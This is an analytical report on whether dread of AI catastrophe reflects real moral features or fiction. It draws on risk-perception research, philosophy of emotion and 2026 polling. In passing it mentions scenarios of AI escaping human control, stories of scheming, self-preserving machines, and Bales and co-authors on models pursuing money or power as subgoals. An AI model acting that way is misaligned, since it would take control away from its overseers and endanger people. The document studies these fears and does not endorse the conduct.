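# Whether dread of AI catastrophe tracks real moral features or fiction-driven alarm

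## What is in dispute about fear of AI catastrophe

Fear of AI catastrophe is the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It drew wide attention in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to disaster that worry people, in which humans either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Two competing explanations of the fear disagree about where it comes from, and so about how much attention it deserves.

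On the moral-features explanation, people are afraid because AI has features that give good moral reason for fear. One is uncontrollability, which means that people cannot direct, correct or stop a system once it is running. Another is irreversibility, which means that nobody can undo a harm or recover from it. A third is imposition without consent, which means exposing people to a risk that they have neither accepted nor had a say in. Bengio and his co-authors combined the first two when they warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", a line quoted in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adds that existential risks offer no second chance, unlike cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) lays out his reasoning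 premise by premise. A person may sense these features without being able to state them, much as the philosopher Sabine Roeser holds that emotions can reveal the moral side of a risk.

If fiction explains the fear, people would be about as afraid whatever the technology were like. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, describe Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films, as a "charismatic" threat because it strikes people as superhuman, like the leaders the sociologist Max Weber described. They argue that its story spreads easily and draws attention away from duller dangers such as climate change. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats tales of scheming, self-preserving machines as evidence more about the people who tell them than about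 language models. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the field's bold predictions to vague theory, the worldviews of the people making them, and opportunism. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, attributes stories of rogue AI to a financial motive, since they generate press and impress investors.

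People who attribute fear of AI catastrophe to fiction often also claim that the danger is not real, but that claim needs a separate argument. Agar and Vilaça argue only that Skynet's charisma probably makes people worry more than they should. They grant that a hostile superintelligence is possible and decline to estimate how likely it is. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, goes further and tells readers that they need not worry about extinction within five years, a forecast that no fact about films could establish. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023), in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, called the catastrophe scenarios science fiction, but he based that verdict on what AI could do in 2023, when in his view it executed specific tasks and could not plan. The verdict therefore needs to be reassessed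 as AI changes.

People who argue about AI risk in public do seem to disagree about the technology. Koçak and colleagues used a set of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two camps disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Yampolskiy and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems are like. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. This slightly favours the moral-features explanation, since it suggests that evidence could shift the debate. But the study covers only the reasons that speakers gave aloud, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds them, so even a guest who reasons carefully on air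 could have a fear that began with fiction.

### Dread as psychologists measure it

In risk research, dread is how bad a hazard feels when people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfairly distributed and involuntary. The idea goes back to 1978, when Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. Scores on some scales were correlated across hazards, so the researchers could summarise the nine scales with two factors. Slovic's 1987 article "Perception of risk", in *Science*, gave a fuller list of characteristics for each factor. *Honors 101*, a course page at California State University, Sacramento, gives a shortened version of that list.

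| Factor | A hazard scores high if people see it as |
|---|---|
| Dread | uncontrollable; dreaded; fatal in its consequences; inequitable; catastrophic rather than individual; a high risk to future generations; not easily reduced; increasing; involuntary |
| Unknown risk | not observable; unknown to those exposed; delayed in its effects; new; unknown to science |

Nuclear power is the standard example of a hazard high on the dread factor, and X-rays of one that is low.

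Neither row lists irreversibility. It is covered only indirectly, by the items on risk to future generations and risks that are not easily reduced. A pollutant may threaten people's grandchildren even if they could clean it up. Whether a risk is easily reduced depends on what people can do before the harm, not on whether they can undo it afterwards. A questionnaire that copied Slovic's items could therefore record a great deal of dread of AI without showing whether anyone had the permanence of the outcome in mind.

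The other two features fit the scales better, though not perfectly. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study, with its original wording, on 75 American adults recruited online in 2013. The control scale asks how far you can, "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury". Commercial aviation scores badly on this scale because a passenger can do nothing in a falling plane, even though pilots control planes very well. Fear of losing control of AI, by contrast, is about whether anybody could stop the system. A person might give AI the worst possible score on the 1978 scale and mean only that someone else makes the decisions.

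The classification of consent has also changed. In 1978 involuntariness was grouped with unknown risk. Slovic's later work grouped it with dread, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found that involuntariness and lack of control both contributed more strongly to dread than in the original data. The two are hard to separate because people largely rated the same hazards as involuntary and uncontrollable (the correlation across the 30 hazards had a magnitude of 0.80). A high dread score therefore indicates that a hazard disturbs people, but not whether involuntariness or lack of control is the cause.

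Even so, the pattern is stable. The rank order of perceived risk in 2013 correlated at 0.83 with the order in 1978, in a smaller and more varied sample. People rated nuclear power the least voluntary, least controllable and most dreaded of the 30 hazards, and riskier overall than motor vehicles, which kill and injure far more people each year. That gap could be a mistake, or it could be a response to things a death count leaves out, such as who chose the risk and how many people would die at once. AI was not on the list, but much of the dispute over AI is about which of these readings applies to it.

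### Tracking and fitting

A fear tracks a feature if people have the fear because the feature is present, and would fear less if it were absent. Some changes in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data look like tracking. Between 1978 and 2013, ratings of how catastrophic a hazard is fell by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale for spray cans and by almost a point for pesticides. Fox-Glassman and Weber connect these drops with tighter regulation of both products. If they are right, people's perceptions changed because the hazards became milder. But they offered this explanation after seeing the ratings and did not test it.

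Agar and Vilaça similarly distinguish between intrinsic causes of a change in worry, which give people new evidence about the threat, and extrinsic causes, which do not. A new scientific report on the climate would be an intrinsic cause of more worry, while a new film with attractive actors would be an extrinsic one. They conjecture that both kinds of cause contributed to worry about AI after ChatGPT arrived, but they do not estimate how much each contributed.

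A fear is fitting if its object is dangerous in the way the person feels it to be, however the fear arose. Philosophers distinguish fittingness from warrant, which depends on how things look to the person who has the emotion. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) gives the example of someone who mistakenly believes, through no fault of their own, that they have won the lottery. Their joy is warranted but not fitting.

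A person who lives below a dam might fear that cracks in the wall will make it burst. There are four possibilities.

| | The dam is cracked | The dam is sound |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster film caused the fear | Fitting by luck | Unfitting, and poorly formed |
| An engineer's report caused the fear | Fitting, and tracks the cracks | Unfitting though carefully formed: the engineer's gauge was faulty |

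The filmgoer below the cracked dam is right to be afraid but deserves no credit for it, because the film would have produced the same fear if the dam had been sound. The reader of the faulty report did everything one could ask but fears a danger that doesn't exist. Only the fear in the bottom left cell tracks whether the dam is cracked.

In the case of AI, as in the dam example, the origin of a fear does not settle whether it is warranted. Evidence that films cause the fear leaves that question open, and so does evidence that it comes from careful reasoning. Answering it requires examining the danger itself, just as someone would have to inspect the dam. Agar and Vilaça in effect accept this when they discuss *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about a sudden ice age that climate scientists do not take seriously. The film raised concern about the climate by an extrinsic route, and may have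 brought that concern closer to the level the real problem deserves.

Whether a fear is fitting also depends on how strong it is. Blatter's working definition requires only a non-trivial probability of harm to something people value, anything above zero and below one. Fear of AI catastrophe easily meets that requirement, but so does fear of an alien battle fleet, an example Agar and Vilaça use to show that mere possibility counts for little. It is harder to determine how much fear the danger justifies. Someone may be responding to a real feature of AI and still be far more or far less afraid than the facts warrant.

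### How images become estimates

The fiction explanation requires some way for films to change what people believe about the world. The usual candidate is the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples or images of it come to mind. This is a reasonable rule of thumb because common events are usually easy to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, as a well-made film or a week of news coverage can.

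The 2013 data contain a possible case here too. Between 1978 and 2013, ratings of how catastrophic a hazard is rose by two points for general aviation and by nearly as much for handguns. Participants in 2013 answered in August, weeks after an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida left seven people dead. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that these vivid events pushed the ratings up. That is plausible, but again nobody tested it, and if mass shootings had in fact become more common, part of the rise for handguns would track a real change in the hazard.

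AI catastrophe is an unusual case for this heuristic because it has never happened. Whatever comes to mind when people think about it must be a film, a written scenario or an extrapolation from some smaller incident. This makes the fiction explanation plausible even before anyone has collected evidence for it. But the heuristic can also produce too little fear. People on flood plains have prepared badly because they had trouble picturing floods that had never occurred. Similarly, someone whose only image of AI catastrophe is Skynet might dismiss the idea as a film plot.

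### Whose alarm

People who fear AI fall into at least three groups, and each group's alarm needs to be judged separately. One group, the public, mostly encounters the question through the media. A September 2026 poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) found that most Americans see some risk of this. Few of them are in a position to inspect the technology. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's views of AI depend on how close they are to it, what they know about it and how the media frame it. If fiction drives the fear in any group, it is most likely to be this one.

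AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk despite their technical knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found one cluster who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. This could be because learning about those ideas raises concern, or because people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

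Company leaders know things that others do not, and they have something to sell. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so their warnings often concern progress that outsiders cannot observe. The same companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up that progress. Michael Serazio argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning of extinction also advertises the product's extraordinary power. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. That seems too sweeping. Marcus has a better approach to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who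 left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Marcus trusts Coxon's account of what people inside the laboratories think, but doubts his claims on subjects outside his expertise. Coxon's case also shows that the groups overlap, since many of the best-informed researchers work, or have worked, for the companies.

### The order of the checks

When judging a fear of AI catastrophe, it saves effort to ask first what fear can show about a risk. If an emotion can never count as evidence, its origin matters much less. The next question is what people actually fear, because the charge of believing in science fiction doesn't apply to someone who is worried about losing a job.

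The next questions are about the danger itself: whether advanced AI is uncontrollable, whether its failures would be irreversible, and whether the people who bear the risk ever agreed to it. Whether science fiction produces the fear is a question for psychologists, and it can come after these because a fear that comes from a film may still fit the danger. If fiction is a cause, the next question is whether that discredits the fear. The last two questions concern the accusations of doomerism and hype made against people who sound the alarm. "Doomer" is a usually pejorative word for someone who thinks AI catastrophe likely. Either accusation can be true of a person who is right about the danger, so we need to judge both whether it is true and what it would prove.

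## What fear can and cannot show about AI risk

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks emotions can hold information about risk. People who dismiss a fear of AI as emotional usually assume otherwise. If Roeser is right, a frightened person may have noticed something a calm analyst missed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks strong fear stops people from asking how likely a harm is. Both could be right, because Roeser is mainly concerned with what makes a risk morally troubling and Sunstein with how people handle its probability.

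### Emotions as moral perception

Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), points to evidence that people can fear a technology without having the facts wrong, although experts often treat such fear as a sign of error. When Slovic and his colleagues asked laypeople how many deaths various activities and technologies cause each year, the estimates were close to those of experts. The two groups disagreed much more about how risky each one was. Experts mostly meant annual deaths by "risk", while laypeople also considered such things as whether people choose the risk and who gets the benefits, so someone could know the death toll and still have a reason to object.

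Roeser's comparison between the chronic risk of road traffic and the one-off catastrophe of a nuclear meltdown bears directly on AI. A standard risk calculation treats the two as equal if probability multiplied by harm is the same for both. But people can learn from road accidents and make driving safer, whereas a meltdown may be impossible to stop once it starts and may harm people for generations. Roeser thinks this can make the meltdown morally worse, and that someone who dreads it more may be responding to a real difference that the calculation leaves out.

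Most researchers who study emotion and risk would describe that person differently. They use dual process theory, which divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast, intuitive and emotional, and it often misleads. System 2 is slow and analytical, and people should rely on it when accuracy matters. On this view, dread of a meltdown belongs to System 1, and careful analysis should correct it.

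Roeser objects that many emotions do not fit in either system, because they involve feeling and judgement at once. Guilt has to hurt, but it also includes the belief that one has done something wrong. Indignation about a risk likewise includes the belief that somebody has treated people unfairly, which others can examine and dispute. She also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whose brain damage had removed their emotions but left their IQ scores intact. These patients still knew in the abstract that lying and stealing are wrong, but in real situations they behaved inconsiderately and could not make moral decisions. In a gambling game, they took risks that other people refuse.

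Damasio's work is good evidence that people need emotions to judge risks well, but it does not show that any particular fear, including the fear of AI, is accurate. Players in the gambling game can learn from the money they lose, while nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophe.

Roeser is more cautious about fear than about other emotions. She finds it fairly easy to explain why sympathy and indignation belong in debates about risk. She calls fear ambiguous because it can alert people to a moral problem but can also come from false information or a phobia. Fear of flying, for instance, often persists despite good evidence that planes are safe. But she also cites a survey in which scientists worried more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, and she infers that their fear came from understanding the subject. Her inference is plausible, though the survey could not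 rule out other explanations.

Roeser's remedy depends on what the fear is about. If it concerns facts, then facts should correct it, preferably in a form that people can take in emotionally. The fear that AI will escape human control is largely about facts, so by her own standard it needs a factual check. Indignation that a few companies are taking a risk on everyone's behalf is more of a moral response, though it also assumes that the risk exists.

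### The 2020 symposium

Roeser developed this theory in a 2018 book, *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, and three philosophers criticised it in a journal symposium two years later. One of the critiques, *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (Nyholm 2020), opens with Arizona residents who threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. An Uber test car had killed a local person. One resident told a reporter, "I don't want to be their real-world mistake."

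Nyholm agrees with Roeser that such people should consult their emotions when they think about the risk. He argues that emotions make people aware of what they value, and that ethical reasoning should draw on all of a person's values and therefore on emotions. He sees no need for Roeser's further claim that people use emotions to perceive moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels. He points out that most philosophers, including many who believe such facts exist, deny that anyone can perceive them. A case for listening to emotions will convince few people if it depends on this claim.

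Roeser (2020), in a reply to her critics also titled *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, accepts that readers can adopt her practical conclusions without her moral realism. She keeps it because she thinks the alternative is relativism. Arguments have to start somewhere, she says, and a racist can reason consistently from the premise that people are not of equal worth. She wants to be able to say that this premise is false.

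Whether Nyholm or Roeser is right, somebody who fears AI because they think it is uncontrollable still has to find out whether it is. On Nyholm's account, the Arizonan's anger shows that he cares about being asked before a company tests its cars around him, but not that the company failed to ask. Roeser's account also requires checking the facts, because she holds that moral truths depend on ordinary facts and that people need empirical knowledge to perceive them.

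Madeleine Hayenhjelm raised an objection that is more serious for AI. Emotions seem most reliable when people can see the whole situation, as when someone sees a child in danger. In decisions about risk, people usually react to a description instead, and its writer has already chosen which features stand out. Roeser replies that emotions can also help people think about complex and distant situations. She concedes that they are less reliable there, but adds that reasoning is also less reliable in complex cases. Her reply defends a role for emotion but does not solve the problem Hayenhjelm raised. Everyone who fears AI catastrophe is reacting to somebody's description of it, and a film and a technical report emphasise very different things.

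Hayenhjelm also asked how anyone could tell a correct moral emotion from a mistaken one. Roeser offers no simple test. She recommends that people compare their reactions with those of others who see the matter differently, and warns that agreement can be worse than disagreement because it may hide a shared mistake. She says moral knowledge requires empirical knowledge to get the facts right, logic to reason consistently, and emotions to grasp what matters morally. Each of these can fail and needs its own kind of check, so a strong feeling cannot verify a measurement.

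### From human needs to AI

Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, apply the theory to AI, beginning with human needs. They take from the philosopher Soran Reader the idea that a need is something a being cannot lack without damage to its existence. Human values grow out of such needs. People value trust, for example, because they need relationships. Emotions, in turn, are judgements about things a person values, an idea they take from Martha Nussbaum. Grief, for instance, is a response to the loss of a relationship that mattered.

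Danielsen and Roeser argue that AI has no needs because it has no living body. Without needs, they say, it cannot have human values, and without those values it cannot have the emotions that ethical decisions require. Nussbaum similarly thinks that a being that does not risk death cannot have courage. Danielsen and Roeser conclude that AI should at most support decisions that affect human values and should never replace the people who make them.

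Danielsen and Roeser consider the objection that AI has needs of its own, such as data. They answer that AI needs data in the same sense that a car needs fuel, which only makes sense by reference to what people want from the car. They also discuss a suggestion by Bales and co-authors (2024) that advanced models may pursue goals and adopt subgoals, such as acquiring money or power. Danielsen and Roeser allow that these subgoals might play the part that needs play in humans, but say that any values built on them would not be moral ones. Many people who fear a loss of control start from the same possibility, but Danielsen and Roeser use it only to explain how AI differs from people.

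Danielsen and Roeser's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From around 2005 the Dutch tax authorities used an automated system that gave extra scrutiny to families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds. The authorities blacklisted families that made small mistakes and demanded enormous repayments from them. Many families were ruined, and some lost custody of their children. For years, nobody in government responded to their complaints. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned over it in 2021. Danielsen and Roeser argue that compassion could have alerted officials to what was happening.

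The case supports Danielsen and Roeser's practical advice better than it supports their theory. The officials who ignored the families had bodies, needs and emotions, and people had built the racist assumptions into the system, so having needs does not guarantee compassion. Danielsen and Roeser partly accept this, since they grant that emotions can be biased and ask for "emotional deliberation", in which people reflect critically on what they feel. We also don't know whether a system without emotions could learn to predict which decisions people would find unjust, or whether that would be good enough for some purposes.

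The argument also doesn't by itself support fear of extinction. Danielsen and Roeser mention existential risk only briefly, as a concern that some people hold and others regard as a distraction. They worry that institutions will hand moral decisions to systems that cannot care about the people affected. That could happen even with AI that its owners control completely, and the Dutch system largely did what its designers built it to do. An argument that AI's lack of compassion will lead to human extinction would also need to establish that AI systems will gain enough power to cause it, that they will act in ways that do cause it, and that people will be unable to stop them. Those are claims about the technology, and the theory of emotions doesn't provide evidence for them.

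Danielsen and Roeser also recommend using art to bring out emotions about AI. They discuss an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen in which a scientist, helped by a language model, looks forward to a future where technology replaces eyesight and everyone sees the same thing. A listener may fear losing something central to being human, and that fear can prompt them to ask what eyesight and a personal point of view are worth, without treating the play as a forecast. In the 2020 symposium, Steffen Steinert doubted that art reliably improves people's emotional judgement, and Roeser agreed that it can manipulate and distort.

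### Probability neglect

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to its likelihood. This differs from the availability heuristic, in which people do consider how likely a harm is but judge it poorly, although vivid images can cause both.

His clearest evidence comes from a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked participants to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and say what they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a painful but harmless electric shock.

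| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Payments to avoid the fine rose roughly in line with its probability, but payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half when its probability was 99 times as high.

Sunstein then ran his own experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, which was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. At each risk level, some students read a plain description of the cancer and others read a gruesome one. With the plain description, the tenfold higher risk raised the average payment by 173 per cent, from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome description, it raised the average by only 81 per cent, from about $133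 to $241. This fits his theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

The plain description also produced much less than the tenfold increase that standard theory predicts. Sunstein acknowledges that even calm people often respond weakly to differences between small probabilities. In one study, people would pay the same amount on average to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against a risk of 1 in 10,000,000. Part of what looks like panic about remote risks may be difficulty with small probabilities.

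In another experiment he reports, people stated the most they would pay for various risky investments, and they sensibly took the chances of loss into account. But their reported worry hardly changed with those chances. If fear of AI works the same way, its intensity is a poor guide to the likelihood of catastrophe, even in someone who makes reasonable decisions.

Probability neglect can also make people too relaxed. When researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. They apparently rounded the risk down to zero, although it adds up over a lifetime of driving. People tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and someone who considers AI safe may neglect probability as much as someone who dreads it.

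Sunstein uses these findings to argue against the idea that laypeople have a "rival rationality" that experts should learn from. He thinks that when the public worries far more than experts do, it is often because people neglect probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) add in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that this neglect leads to harmful overreaction in both private life and politics.

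One of his examples could support Roeser instead. In studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people judged nuclear waste much more threatening than radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the stated risk was identical. People produce nuclear waste and decide where to put it, so some of the extra reaction may be a moral response to those decisions. But people reacted to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Concern about fairness does not explain why a tenfold difference in risk did not change their reaction.

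### Moral character and probability

Roeser and Sunstein agree more than their conclusions suggest. Roeser (2021), in *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that emotions "can cloud our understanding of quantitative information about risks". Sunstein grants that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. They still disagree about how much public fear each point explains. But both positions allow a distinction between a risk's probability and its moral character, which includes whether the harm would be permanent, who would suffer it and whether they had a say. A fear can therefore be a sound response to a risk's moral character even when it is a useless guide to the risk's probability.

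Suppose a company plans to build an AI system that people fear could cause human extinction. Suppose also that careful investigators estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000, then find a flaw in their work and revise the estimate to 1 in 10. The outcome itself has not changed. It would still be permanent and kill people who never agreed to the project, and the company would still be taking the risk.

| Part of the fear | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 10 |
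|---|---|---|
| "This could never be undone" | Correct | Correct |
| "Nobody asked us" | Correct | Correct, and a graver complaint |
| "This may well happen to us" | Mistaken | Correct |
| "We should give up a great deal to prevent it" | Depends on the cost | Correct on almost any view |

The revised chance is 10,000 times the original one. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) rises from 80,000 to 800 million. A person can't feel 10,000 times as afraid and doesn't need to, but they should expect the catastrophe more strongly and be willing to sacrifice more to avoid it. If neither changes, they were either too worried at first or are not worried enough now.

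Even at the lower figure, a government should take the project seriously. An individual might reasonably get on with life under a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, but that chance amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Sunstein similarly argues that one person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but regulators should not if 200 million people face it.

The second row of the table shows that the two properties are not fully independent. People impose tiny risks on one another all the time, for instance by driving, and few think this is seriously wrong. So the complaint about consent has the same basis at either probability but becomes more serious as the danger grows.

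We can also change the moral character of the risk and keep its probability fixed. Suppose the chance of failure is still 1 in 10, but failure would only wipe the company's own computers, the company has backups, and its owners have accepted the risk. There would then be no basis for anger on behalf of outsiders, or for the thought that nobody could undo the damage.

Real cases are harder because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Sunstein allows an exception when people cannot assign probabilities. He says they may then do well to follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This makes fear of AI catastrophe easier to defend than the electric shock study would suggest. But the principle doesn't help when every option has a terrible worst case. Nobody could apply it to every conceivable disaster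 either, so someone who wants to use it for AI still needs evidence, independent of the fear, that catastrophe is more than a bare possibility.

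## Finding out what people fear about AI

Two people can tell a pollster that AI worries them when one expects to lose their job and the other expects everyone to die. An investigator needs to know what outcome a person has in mind before trying to explain their fear. It also helps to ask how likely they think that outcome is and how much it troubles them, because people can believe in a danger without fearing it. Many surveys measure only one of these things, and journalists may call the result "fear" whichever it measured.

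### General unease

Much of the polling on AI measures general unease. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has grown over the years, and so has worry about job losses. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten respondents wanted AI to stay under human control.

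None of these answers amounts to fear of AI catastrophe. Someone may want human control because they don't trust a program to approve their mortgage or read their scan. Counting general unease as dread of extinction overstates how many people feel that dread.

More specific questions help show what people fear about AI. Discourse Data 4 Policy's *Threats of AI Scale* describes a questionnaire based on the idea that people see different threats in different functions of AI and different fields of use. A person might welcome an AI system that recognises tumours and object to one that decides who gets treatment, and their answer to a single question about "AI" would average the two reactions.

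### Polls about extinction

Polls that do mention extinction give very different figures. The lowest 2026 figure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and the highest comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figures from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and from a poll in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) fall between these two.

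| Source and date of poll | What respondents expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

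Much of the spread in these results probably comes from wording. People who call extinction likely are making a forecast, but people can be concerned about something they think improbable, and they can agree that AI could end humanity if they think it is merely possible. YouGov's March question was about any technology, so some people may have had nuclear weapons in mind. Part of the difference could also be a real rise in concern, since the Express Tribune linked the September results to recent warnings from people in the industry.

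On the same day, Common Dreams and The Express Tribune published reports that seem to describe the same poll. Common Dreams' headline said that 63 per cent of Americans fear the end of humanity, while The Express Tribune said that about two-thirds see a moderate risk of it. Seeing a risk is different from fearing it, since most people see some risk of a house fire but don't live in fear of one.

Asking the same question over time is a better way to detect change. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern had risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44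 per cent.

Neither main explanation of the fear accounts for that split. AI became far more capable for everyone over those three years, so a fear that simply followed the technology should have grown in both groups. Films don't explain the split either, since liberals weren't the only people watching them. Political loyalties, news sources and trust in the companies could all affect how people respond to the same developments, but the poll doesn't show which of them did.

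Questions can also lead people towards an answer. A question about human extinction presents a vivid image and requires an answer even from people who had never considered the idea. The answer options matter too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier surveys and concludes that Americans are consistently more concerned than excited about AI. But when a survey lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, a substantial proportion do. To avoid suggesting fears, a pollster can begin with an open question about what, if anything, worries people about AI, and mention extinction only afterwards.

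Asking about other dangers on the same scale shows how fear of extinction compares with other worries. In YouGov's March survey, 41 per cent were concerned about a technology ending the human race, but 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 79 per cent about children's development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public is hopeful about scientific advances, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing AI down without stopping it. Extinction is a common worry in these polls but not the leading one.

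The percentages reveal little about why people worry. Quinnipiac's poll is the most informative because it distinguishes the danger of AI itself from the danger of people using it. Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. Someone with that fear may think that AI is perfectly controllable but that the wrong people will control it, so evidence that AI obeys its operators wouldn't reassure them.

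### Belief without alarm

A second result from Jain's poll is harder to interpret. Although 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25 per cent of all voters, left AI off their list.

Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which may be true. But a list of only two issues could omit extinction even if it ranked third, and voters may choose issues that they expect a politician to act on. They may also think of extinction as far off, or have said "likely" without much thought. Whatever the reason, a stated belief that extinction is likely should not be read as fear of it. These voters seem to show the reverse of Sunstein's probability neglect, since they accept a high probability of extinction but worry about other things.

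### Seventy-one scenarios

The most detailed evidence on particular outcomes comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people about 71 things that AI might do or be in ten years. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random, so each statement received about 230 ratings. For each one, people indicated whether they expected it to happen, how risky and how useful it would be, and whether it was good or bad overall. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, with zero as the midpoint. A score of +18 for expectation therefore means that people leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that 18 per cent of them expected it.

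| In ten years, AI ... | Expected to happen | Risk | Good (+) or bad (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +67 | −51 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −34 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −46 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | +39 | −43 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −43 |

On average, the respondents leaned towards expecting that people would lose control of AI within ten years, but against expecting that AI would destroy humanity. When they chose a priority for governing AI, some 45 per cent picked human control and supervision, and 13 per cent picked transparency, the next most popular choice. Many people who worry about control therefore aren't picturing extinction, and a questionnaire that asks only about extinction wouldn't capture their concern. However, the statement about control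 didn't specify that the loss would be permanent, so even someone who fully expected it might not have been thinking of an AI catastrophe.

We should be careful about taking the scores literally. People rated the destruction of humanity about as bad as AI that "leads to personal loneliness", which scored −44. Few can have meant to equate the two. Most would have seen at most one of the two statements, and they were answering on a six-point scale. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions instead of careful assessments, and that they know little about the motives behind any single rating.

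The study's main statistical finding was that people's overall evaluations of developments followed perceived risk and benefit but not expected likelihood. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between evaluation and expected likelihood was a negligible 0.05. Risk and benefit together explained about 96 per cent of the differences in evaluation, and benefit had the greater weight.

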